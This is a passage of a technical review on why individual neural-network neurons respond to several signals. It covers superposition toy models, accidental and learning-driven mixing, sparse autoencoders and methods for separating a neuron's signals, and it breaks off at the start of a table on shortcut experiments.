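Explaining how a particular network recognises fire engines requires the first two. Supporting the conjecture about opposing signals requires the first and the third, plus evidence about the cause. The second isn't necessary for that, because conflicting examples could separate two neurons early in training even if the finished network hardly uses either.

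## Why one neuron responds to several inputs

Many neurons do not count as specialists because a second signal explains a large part of their response. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an example published in 2017, in which one neuron in an image network responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity.

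According to the conjecture, opposing signals should make neurons specialise to one signal each. Several known causes instead make a neuron respond to more than one signal, and some of these causes have the strongest effect when the signals exclude or contradict each other.

### Mixing when there is enough room

Superposition is the most popular explanation for mixed neurons, but a neuron can be mixed without it. The earlier neurons that compute R + G and R − G + 1 are both mixed, but the next layer can recover the red value exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rotation of two signals to distinguish mixing from superposition. After the rotation, the directions that carry the two signals are still perpendicular, so neither signal disturbs the other. In superposition, the directions overlap, but a single decoder can still recover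 each signal to a chosen accuracy.

Mixing can also be useful for a calculation. A network that has to multiply x by y can use the identity

4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)²

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Those neurons respond to x + y or x − y, so a researcher who tested them for x and y separately would call them all mixed, although the task involves only two signals.

Two other explanations for mixing that don't involve superposition are more speculative. A network might encode a signal non-linearly, so that no direction in activation space corresponds to it. Or it might memorise examples with arbitrary codes, as a lookup table does, so that a single neuron would mean little on its own. Both are possible in principle, but trained networks seem to store much of their information along directions.

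### A toy model with too little room

Elhage and colleagues built a small model to find out when superposition occurs. It compresses n signals, x₁ to xₙ, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one signal, and the model reads the signal back along the same direction. Each signal is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

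loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on signal i counts.

In a model with five input signals of different importance and two hidden numbers, the number of signals the model kept depended on sparsity. When the signals were always active, the model kept only the two most important ones and gave them perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, it kept four signals, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

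A smaller case with two signals and one hidden number shows why. Each signal is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The model can drop either signal, or it can store both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first signal and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are present, in which case h is 0 and the model misses both. If the first signal has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the expected loss is Ip for dropping the second, p for dropping the first, and (1 + I)p² for storing both.

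| Importance of second signal | How often each is present | Drop second | Share | Drop first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.1 | Drop the second |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Share |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.21 | 0.1 | Give the second its own dimension |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 | Drop either one |

Sharing a neuron is the best option when the signals are rare and about equally important. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models switched abruptly between dropping a signal, sharing a neuron between signals and giving a signal its own neuron, much as they had predicted by calculation.

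Rarity is shorthand for a more general condition for sharing. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) analyses a related model with independent signals that average zero. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing a dimension can help in that model only if the ratio of a signal's average fourth power to the square of its average square is more than three. For a signal that is usually 0 and occasionally 1 or −1, this ratio is one divided by the fraction of the time it is active, so it must be active less than a third of the time. A signal spread evenly across its range has a ratio of only 1.8, so in that model it either gets its own dimension or isn't represented.

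### Red, green and blue at 120 degrees

Three signals fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two directions, measured by the dot product of unit vectors, is then −½. When one signal is present at strength 1, the readouts for the other two are −½ each, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The network therefore exactly recovers any signal that appears alone, whatever its strength.

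Elhage and colleagues point out that projecting three perpendicular axes onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) produces this triangle. For colour, (1, 1, 1) is the brightness direction. Removing brightness changes the red axis to (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and the green and blue axes change in the same way. Each has a squared length of ⅔, and any two have a dot product of −⅓, so the cosine of the angle between them is −½. Red, green and blue without brightness are therefore exactly this case of superposition.

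| Colour | Channels | Readouts before the ReLU | Recovered channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The code works perfectly for pure red, returns yellow at half strength and gives the same output for white and black. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder, however complicated, could distinguish white from black, because both inputs produce the same hidden numbers.

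Superposition is an unlikely reason for a first-layer neuron to combine raw colour channels. It suits sparse signals, and the channels in photographs are rarely sparse because most pixels contain some red, green and blue. A first layer with dozens of neurons also has enough room to represent the average of each channel in each part of the image. Superposition is a more likely reason for mixing in deeper layers, which may need to represent thousands of rare combinations of colour, texture and shape.

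### What sharing does to individual neurons

The hidden numbers in the first toy model have no activation function, so Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer. One of these models had to output the absolute value of every signal. In this |s| task, conflicting examples tend to push two neurons towards responding to different inputs.

With three signals and six neurons, training produced the expected pairs, with one neuron for the positive side of each signal and one for the negative. The researchers then gave the model 100 signals and only 40 neurons, although separate pairs would have needed 200 neurons. When the signals were usually active, each neuron still carried one signal. When they were rare enough, the model represented more signals than it had neurons, and individual neurons responded to several signals. At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the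 most important signals tended to respond to only one, while others became highly mixed. Even on the task that best suits the conjecture, exclusive specialisation depended on how many neurons the layer had per signal and how rare the signals were.

Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Their strongest responses came almost entirely from the signal with the large weight, and the other signals showed up only in weaker responses.

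Some neurons could be understood only in combination with others. One kind has input weights of 2 for signal A and −½ for signal B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and an error of only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, its activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but an incorrect 4 to B's. A second neuron detects A and strongly suppresses B's output, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

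Which signals share a dimension also depends on how they occur together. The toy models generally kept the directions for correlated signals perpendicular when there was room. With less room, the directions moved closer together, and eventually the models kept only the sum of the signals. Signals that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, because sharing a dimension adds almost no error for such signals.

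This is a problem for the conjecture, because labels in a classification task exclude each other, and the features that identify them often do too. An image with a jet engine rarely contains a beak, so a layer with more features than dimensions can efficiently represent engine and beak at opposite ends of one axis. If the toy model is a good guide here, features that are evidence for different labels are among the most likely to share a neuron.

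### One neuron with two opposite ends

A ReLU neuron can't give a negative response, but it can still carry an opposite pair if its resting response is above zero. Consider

h = max(0, 1 + A − B)

where A and B are each between 0 and 1. The neuron responds with 1 when both are absent, 2 when only A is fully present and 0 when only B is. The next layer can recover A from the amount above 1 and B from the amount below it.

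Similar neurons exist in the brain. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, while macaques looked at thousands of natural images. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's firing rate, then used it to generate images predicted to excite or suppress that neuron most. They also searched more than a million ImageNet photographs for those with the strongest and weakest predicted responses.

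Many of the neurons were active for most images. Some distinct, recognisable features raised their activity above its usual level, and other equally recognisable features lowered it. Between these extremes, a neuron's response changed smoothly with how closely the image resembled the features at each end. Features that excited one neuron often suppressed another. The researchers found the same pattern in the primary visual cortex of macaques and in several visual areas of mice.

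Most of the search relied on the predictive model, although checks on real neurons supported its predictions. In the reviews published with *Dual-feature selectivity*, one reviewer noted that the model was much less accurate in V4 than in primary visual cortex, and that the source of the suppressive features remained unclear. The study does not address how gradient descent would shape an artificial neuron.

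Such a neuron's response alone can't show whether it tracks one signal or two, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases. A red-minus-green neuron gives its resting response to both yellow and grey, just as h is 1 both when A and B are fully present and when neither is. Red minus green looks like one signal because both ends belong to a familiar scale. The two ends of a cortical neuron were often different in kind, so "two" is the more natural description there.

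How later neurons use the response is a better guide to whether the network is using one signal or two. If they add or subtract it, the network is using one signal, the difference between A and B. If some read only what is above the resting level and others only what is below, it is using two. Reading the two sides separately can also recover each signal more accurately. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two independent, equally common signals push a neuron in opposite directions, a linear readout captures at most half the variance of either, however rare they are. A ReLU readout captures about 95% when each is present 5% of the time.

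### Mixing by accident

Neurons can also come to respond to several signals even when the network has enough neurons to give each signal its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They attribute it to random starting weights, which may link two unrelated signals to the same neuron by chance, and to training, which then strengthens the overlap.

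Their main example resembles the toy model of superposition but adds a penalty on the total activity of the hidden layer. Leaving out a constant factor and any interference from other signals, each positive weight w that links a signal to a neuron grows at the rate

(1 − L²)w − λ

where L is the length of the signal's full list of weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights above λ/(1 − L²) grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when L² = 0.9 and 0.5 when L² = 0.98, so it rises as the model learns. In the end only one neuron carries the signal, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

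Training sometimes puts two signals on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each signal triggers a false output for the other, and the resulting gradient removes the weaker one from the neuron. If their weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the false output, so there is no such gradient to separate them. The neuron then continues to respond to both signals, positively to one and negatively to the other.

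With 256 signals there are 32,640 possible pairs. In a layer of 256 neurons, about 128 of those pairs should share a neuron, and about half of these, 64, should have opposite signs. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per signal, about four mixed neurons should remain. Training runs over this range roughly matched the estimate.

In this model, a conflict during training moves signals onto separate neurons, much as the conjecture describes. But the conflict arises because two signals on one neuron cause errors in each other's outputs, not because labels conflict. The training examples also never contain two signals at once, so an opposite pair can share a neuron without adding error. If the signals sometimes appeared together, sharing would cause errors that training could reduce by separating the signals.

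Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental mixing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a related hypothesis about dropout, which encourages a network to store signals redundantly. For example, ten neurons have room for eight signals, but not for two separate copies of each.

If mixing is partly an accident of initialisation, a different initialisation should reduce it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), models whose biases started out negative on average developed neurons about as pure as those in the best model trained with an activity penalty, and reached a lower loss. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is fairly strong, which probably makes it harder for the neuron to learn to respond to a second, weaker signal.

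### Mixing because it speeds up learning

In some tasks, mixed neurons are the quickest for a network to learn. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network to list an object's properties, given the object and one of three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. A tidy solution would have a separate group of neurons for each context.

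Training produced no such neurons. One group was active on every example, and three other groups were each active in two of the three contexts. The table shows how these groups could produce a property that applies only in context A.

| Context | Always active | Active in A and B | Active in A and C | Active in B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | off | 1 |
| B | ⅓ | ⅓ | off | −⅔ | 0 |
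| C | ⅓ | off | ⅓ | −⅔ | 0 |

The first group supplies the average over the three contexts, and the others correct it. Each correction causes an error that another group has to cancel.

Jarvis and colleagues identified the groups by building linear networks in which fixed gates switch groups of neurons on and off, then looking for one that behaved like the ReLU network throughout training. The two-context version matched its loss and outputs closely. A version with one group per context learned more slowly and didn't match. A group learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated over the examples that activate it. Using fewer of the available inputs or outputs can only weaken the strongest of those correlations, so neurons that serve several contexts learn faster.

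More contexts made the neurons less specialised. With four contexts, each correcting group was active in three, and with five, it was active in four. Adding a second hidden layer didn't produce context-specific neurons either. The network already had more neurons than it needed, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the result.

By design, this task gives the same object opposing labels: if a property applies only in context A, the correct output is 1 in A and 0 in B and C. The object is therefore a strong feature shared by examples with conflicting labels, much like a blue sky behind planes and birds. The neurons differentiated into groups that were active in different contexts, but none specialised in a single context. Within its narrow setting, this is the clearest theoretical evidence against exclusive specialisation. Objects and contexts each have their own input, the theory assumes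 that the data have a convenient mathematical structure, and the method explains little if a network needs many different groups.

A network can also share neurons between inputs as part of how it computes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied small networks that learn logical rules. To detect "red and round", such a network can send both inputs to several neurons that each compute max(0, red + round − 1). These neurons form the rule's code, and codes for different rules overlap.

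Suppose the rule "red and round" uses neurons 1 and 2, and the rule "blue and striped" uses neurons 2 and 3. An object that is red and blue, but neither round nor striped, wrongly activates neuron 2. Neurons 1 and 3 stay inactive, so the next layer can still compute that neither rule applies. Neuron 2 therefore helps detect both combinations, even though it responds to several inputs. Adler and colleagues found such combinations of neurons, or codes, far more often than chance would produce in networks trained by gradient descent. Accuracy broke down when a task needed more codes than the network could fit.

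### How the causes could be distinguished

A mixed neuron looks much the same whatever caused it, but different causes should lead to different results when a researcher widens the layer or retrains the network from new starting weights. The predictions below are extrapolations from the toy models.

| Cause | Main condition | A wider layer | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More useful signals than neurons, each rarely active | Less mixing, unless the network adds more signals | Similar pairings, where correlations in the data favour them |
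| Accident | Pressure towards few active neurons, and signals that rarely occur together | Mixing fades slowly | Different pairings |
| Faster learning | Examples that share structure across contexts | Little change | Similar groups |
| Rotated signals | Little pressure to line up with neurons | Little change | Different mixtures |

More than one cause may be at work in the same neuron, and real networks meet several of these conditions at once.

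### Cats, dogs and pets

All of this assumes that signals can be counted, but the count depends on how they are defined. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs responds to two signals if each species counts as one, but to a single signal if "pet" does. Similarly, a neuron that responds to tomatoes and fire engines could be described as responding to two kinds of object or to the colour red. The neuron that responds to animal faces and car bodies seems more clearly mixed only because no ordinary word covers both.

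*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds the same difficulty in language models. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding only to the word, even though it appears to mix two meanings. Measures of mixing that overlook this can count one signal as two.

Whether a neuron responds to only one signal depends on what counts as a signal. If any function of the input counts, every neuron has a single signal, because it tracks the function it computes. But almost every neuron responds to several signals if they can be as specific as "this shade of red in this corner". A researcher who chooses the list of signals after looking at the neurons can therefore get either answer.

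Signals are best chosen by a standard that doesn't depend on the neuron being judged. Elhage and colleagues favour counting something as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. On this view, cat and car are features, and "cat plus car" is a mixture. They admit that the definition is slightly circular, which matters here because in *Make Haste Slowly*, extra neurons never led to a neuron for a single context. Contexts therefore wouldn't count as features, and the network would no longer be evidence against the claim that neurons specialise to single signals.

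Scherlis and colleagues offer a firmer standard. One can confidently call a neuron mixed if it combines two signals that are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the inputs. Animal faces and car bodies come close to meeting this condition. Cats and dogs don't, because both have fur and ears and are often photographed in living rooms. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph don't meet it either, because they mostly rise and fall together, so this standard doesn't settle whether a neuron that adds them up is mixed.

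## Telling apart the signals that a mixed neuron carries

When a neuron fails the test for a single signal, a researcher needs to know which signals it responds to and how it combines them. The easiest first step is to examine images that activate it only moderately.

### Sampling the whole range of responses

Suppose the earlier neuron, which responds strongly to red and moderately to wheels, has a response equal to 10 times the share of the image that is red, plus 3 if the image contains a wheel. A rose that fills 95% of the frame produces a response of 9.5, a red car that fills 40% produces 4 + 3 = 7, and a grey bicycle produces 3. In a set of 10,000 photographs, the ten strongest responses all come from roses, tomatoes and red curtains, which suggests that the neuron responds only to red. Ten random images from each part of the response range can also include cars and bicycles, which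 show that it responds to wheels too.

| Response | Images in the range | What ten random ones show |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 50 | Ten close-ups of red things |
| 5–8 | 150 | Seven red things without wheels, three red vehicles |
| 2–5 | 1,200 | Eight wheeled things of other colours, two partly red scenes |
| Below 2 | 8,600 | Little red and no wheels |

The third row contains about 960 images of wheeled things. Each produces a response of roughly 3, so together they add about 2,900 to the neuron's total response, while the 50 images in the top row add about 450. Drawing ten images from each range makes the rare, strong responses look more common than they are, so the researcher should record how many images fall in each range.

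In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton sampled images from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the strongest response. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) automated this idea in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They sorted each neuron's non-zero responses into five ranges, then searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts that best overlapped with the places where the neuron's response fell in each range.

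They inspected the labels of 128 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-18 and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts at different activation levels. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31%, using only the strongest activations. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. Another responded to streets at every level, but in more specific settings as its activation rose.

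The 85% figure probably overstates how mixed these neurons are. La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as mixed unless all its labels (up to fifteen) were related, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. The labels also fit loosely, with the average label in the top range covering only 22% of the area where the neuron was active.

A colour label based only on a neuron's weakest responses is poor evidence that the neuron responds to colour. In the lowest range of responses, 93% of the neurons received catch-all labels, often unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". Neurons in untrained networks received the same kind of label, so the method seems to produce such labels when there is no pattern to find.

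*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each neuron in a language model several descriptions. For each neuron, the method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's responses, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has another language model describe each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", responded to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences, and to words such as "a" and "an".

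The best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 at separating matching text from other text, where guessing scores 0.5. An older method with one description per neuron scored 0.64. However, the five descriptions averaged only 0.65, so the improvement depends on picking the best one. The top 1% is also too narrow for a neuron like the invented one, because it would include a few red vehicles but no grey bicycles.

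### Changing one signal at a time

Sampling shows which things accompany a response, but not which of them cause it. For example, photographs of wheels usually show roads too, so either could cause the response. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) addressed this by making pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature that tracks stripes should switch on for the striped bird and off for the plain one. They tested autoencoder features, but the same pairs would work for neurons.

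Finding out how a neuron combines two signals takes four versions of each image. For red and wheels, a researcher could show the same vehicles in grey and in red, with the wheels visible and hidden, and average the responses in each of the four cells. Then

interaction = both − red only − wheel only + neither

The interaction is zero if red adds the same amount with and without a wheel.

| Neuron | Neither | Red only | Wheel only | Both | Interaction |
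|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two signals | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Responds only to the combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Responds to either, but no more to both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The first row shows the invented neuron's responses to vehicles that fill 40% of the frame. This neuron carries two signals. A response of 4 could come from red alone or from a wheel plus a little red, and a later layer can't distinguish the two cases from that response. The second neuron responds to one thing, a red object with wheels. Testing the signals separately would miss this difference, because red and a wheel each raise the second neuron's response by 3.5 when averaged over the grid, which makes it look like another neuron that adds the two.

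A ReLU can create an interaction by itself. If the first neuron had a bias of −3, its totals before the ReLU would be −3, 1, 0 and 4, and their interaction would still be zero. After the ReLU, the responses would be 0, 1, 0 and 4, with an interaction of 3. Both interactions are worth calculating, because the totals show how the neuron combines its inputs and the responses show what later layers receive.

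The interaction is also noisier than the average for any single cell. With n independent images per cell and a standard deviation of s within each cell, the interaction's standard error is 2s/√n, or 0.4 for 100 images and a standard deviation of 2. Using the same vehicles in all four cells usually reduces this error, because differences between vehicles largely cancel. The editing should not introduce any other differences between the cells. For instance, if a low wall hides the wheels, the same wall should stand behind the vehicle in the versions where the wheels are visible.

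### One signal that looks like several

A similar grid can show how often a neuron that seems to mix two meanings of a word, such as "bank", is only detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares pairs of sentences that share a key word, its meaning, both or neither. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar between sentences that shared only the word than between sentences that shared only the meaning. The effects of word and meaning roughly added up, with little interaction between them.

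The researchers then looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond consistently to a particular word and much less to others, selecting them without any information about meaning. Of these form-detecting neurons, 67.3% did not distinguish word senses, meaning that their average responses to two senses of the word differed by less than half a standard deviation. Only 0.1% separated the senses clearly, by more than two standard deviations.

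But word identity probably explains only part of the apparent mixing in GPT-2. Correcting for it reclassified about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as mixed. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors per word.

Brightness can confound a study of colour in the same way. The four patches below pair each of two hues with each of two brightness levels, where brightness is the average of the colour channels.

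| Patch (red, green, blue) | Brightness neuron | Red minus blue | Red channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dark blue (0, 0, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink (1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Light blue (0.4, 0.4, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The brightness neuron responds three times as strongly to pink and light blue as to the dark patches. Someone whose list of candidate signals included colours but not brightness could conclude that the neuron mixes two unrelated colours, although hue does not affect its response. The red-minus-blue neuron responds to hue but not to brightness.

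The red-channel neuron is harder to classify. Changing the hue from blue to red adds 0.6 to its response, lightening the patch adds 0.4, and the interaction is zero. The neuron is therefore an additive mixture if the signals are hue and brightness, but it carries exactly one signal if they are colour channels. Both descriptions fit every response in the table, so more measurements of this kind won't decide between them. This means the neuron that the conjecture predicts can fail a single-signal test just because the researcher chose hue and brightness as the signals.

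### Splitting the neuron by its inputs

Another way to separate signals is to look at which neurons in the layer below produce the response. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this as follows:

1. Collect the 100 images that excite the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate the contribution of every neuron in the layer below, as its activation multiplied by the gradient of the upper neuron's response with respect to it.
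3. Sort the images into groups with similar lists of contributions.
4. Treat each group as a separate "virtual neuron", and assign any new image to the group whose average contributions are closest.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. It separated one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars. It split another's into two more closely related groups, white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Images can also be grouped by the activity of the neuron's whole layer, but that activity reflects everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, an aeroplane or a boat elsewhere in the image could change the grouping. Contributions reflect such objects only if they affect the neuron, and they produced more distinct groups when Dreyer and colleagues compared the image patches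 using CLIP. They did not test the groups on people.

The method suits neurons whose signals rarely occur together. Suppose the invented neuron gets its input from one neuron for red and one for wheels. For a rose, their contributions might be (9, 0), and for a grey bicycle (0, 3), so the two images fall into separate groups. For a red car, the contributions are (4, 3). If the groups' averages are (9, 0) and (0, 3), the car is 5.8 away from the red group and 4 away from the wheel group. The method therefore assigns it to wheels, even though red contributes more. Neither group describes the car well, because both signals are active in that image.

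The method starts from the strongest responses, so it would also need a wider sample to find the wheels at all. A researcher who asks for two groups will get two, even if the neuron carries only one signal.

### Re-describing the layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for signals in the whole layer at once. It tries to rebuild the layer's activations, x, from its longer list of feature activations, f. Each feature has a direction in activation space, usually of length 1, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the feature activations, plus a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which for one input is

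loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, and since activations can't be negative, the easiest way to reduce this penalty is to leave most features at zero.

The penalty favours directions along which the layer's activity often varies. Suppose a red object raises the activity of two neurons by 3 and 4. The penalty is (3 + 4)λ = 7λ if each neuron has its own feature, but 5λ if one feature points in the direction (3, 4), because that vector has length 5. If red objects often produce this pattern, training will tend to give red its own feature, although neither neuron carries red alone.

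Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the earlier catalogue had covered, using two to eight times as many features as neurons. One neuron in the second layer had not fit into any of the catalogue's families. The autoencoder separated its activity into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast, and complex edge and stripe patterns. A count of colour neurons based on the catalogue would have missed this neuron's response to colour contrast. In a later layer, an autoencoder split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

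The features also included curve detectors at angles that no neuron detected. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't show how often the signals in mixed neurons can be separated this cleanly.

The choice of λ can affect whether a layer appears to contain a particular feature. One neuron responded to curves at two very different angles, and the autoencoder described it with two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. As Gorton increased λ, the double-curve feature's strongest response fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

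### What the features depend on

The reconstruction always loses some information, partly because of the penalty. If a signal has strength a and nothing interferes with it, the loss is lowest when its feature's activation is a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a signal of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a signal of strength 0.1 or less gets none.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. If this carries over to images, an autoencoder could easily miss a rare saturated colour. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with some parts held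 at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on how many the researcher asks for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 in perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, is 2λ for two separate features but only about 1.4λ for one combined feature. The larger autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for a combination even if the network treats colour and shape separately, so the grid is a better test of whether a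 neuron adds two signals or needs both.

Leask and colleagues found this kind of combination in GPT-2. A feature for "Einstein", for example, broke down into simpler ones for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In vision models, Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute changed, so medium sizes gave the best compromise.

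The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. Only 30% of the features matched in a pair trained on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features each, and 42% matched in a pair trained on a much smaller model. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty above were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

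Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They used smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. The features that rarely reappeared contributed little to the reconstruction, and together they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. A researcher can therefore train several autoencoders and rely mainly on the features that recur.

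Word identity also makes signals harder to separate. In the GPT-2 and Pythia autoencoders examined in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 18–36% of the features active for a word with several meanings responded alike to both senses. Using a dictionary four times as large barely changed the result for GPT-2. An automatic method had described one feature as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell".

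Choosing the best autoencoder by its scores is also hard. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures for vision autoencoders with a score based on how well a language model could predict each feature's responses from a written explanation. The paper also checked that score in a user study. The common measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

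### The case for keeping neurons as the unit

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they are already part of the network, so nobody has to reconstruct them and their number doesn't depend on a setting chosen afterwards. The usual objection to explaining a network through its neurons is that too many of them take part in each computation for the explanation to be useful.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated this problem by comparing autoencoder features with the coordinates of a layer's output instead of with its neurons. In a language model, each neuron applies its activation function, and another set of weights then mixes the neurons' responses into the layer's output, whose coordinates have no activation function of their own. Measuring the neurons before this mixing reduced the number needed for the verb task about a hundredfold. A better method of estimating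 each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

A single neuron can also have a large and understandable effect. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron had the automatically generated description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions by rescaling this neuron's activation.

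That doesn't show that the neuron has only one role, since all the questions were about capitals. Neuron-level explanations are also long. The Dallas question involved 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They accept that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the best descriptions also scored higher for neurons (0.85 and 0.71 in two language models) than for autoencoder features (0.57 and 0.54 in two others). Because the models differed, the choice of unit may not be the only cause of the gap.

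A more basic reason to study neurons is that the conjecture about opposing signals is a claim about what training does to them. An autoencoder could find a feature for red even if every neuron in the layer were mixed. Its features are still useful for deciding what to test. If a neuron contributes to features for colour contrast and brightness gradients, a grid that varies those two signals can show whether the neuron itself responds to both.

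## An experiment on whether opposing signals cause the separation

No published study appears to test the conjecture directly. One that did would vary how far a signal divides the labels, hold everything else fixed, and count the neurons that respond to that signal alone. The closest work is on shortcuts, which are simple signals that agree with the label in most training examples but not all. A shortcut is usually an opposing signal, because the exceptions push training in the opposite direction from the other examples.

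### The nearest published tests

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, came closest to this experiment. They trained networks with 100 ReLU neurons on strings of +1s and −1s. A hard rule applied to some of the inputs determined the label, while an easier rule applied to other inputs matched the label in a chosen share of examples. When that share was 90%, the neurons split into two sets, one with its largest weights on the easier rule's inputs and the other with its largest weights on the hard rule's inputs.

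They also varied the share, but to study how fast the network learned and how well it retained the easy rule, and they didn't compare the number of exclusive neurons. At a share of about 60%, the weights for the easy rule shrank once the network had learned the hard one, while at high shares they persisted. The weights for a colour that agrees with the label 70% of the time might therefore shrink during training.

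For photographs, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network twice, once to predict the true label and once to predict the shortcut, and counted the neurons with large weights each time. The last column below shows the overlap expected if the two sets of neurons were unrelated, assuming that each layer has 2,048 neurons, as in a standard ResNet-50.

| Image set | Neurons for the label | Neurons for the shortcut | In both | Expected by chance |
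|---|---|---|---|---|
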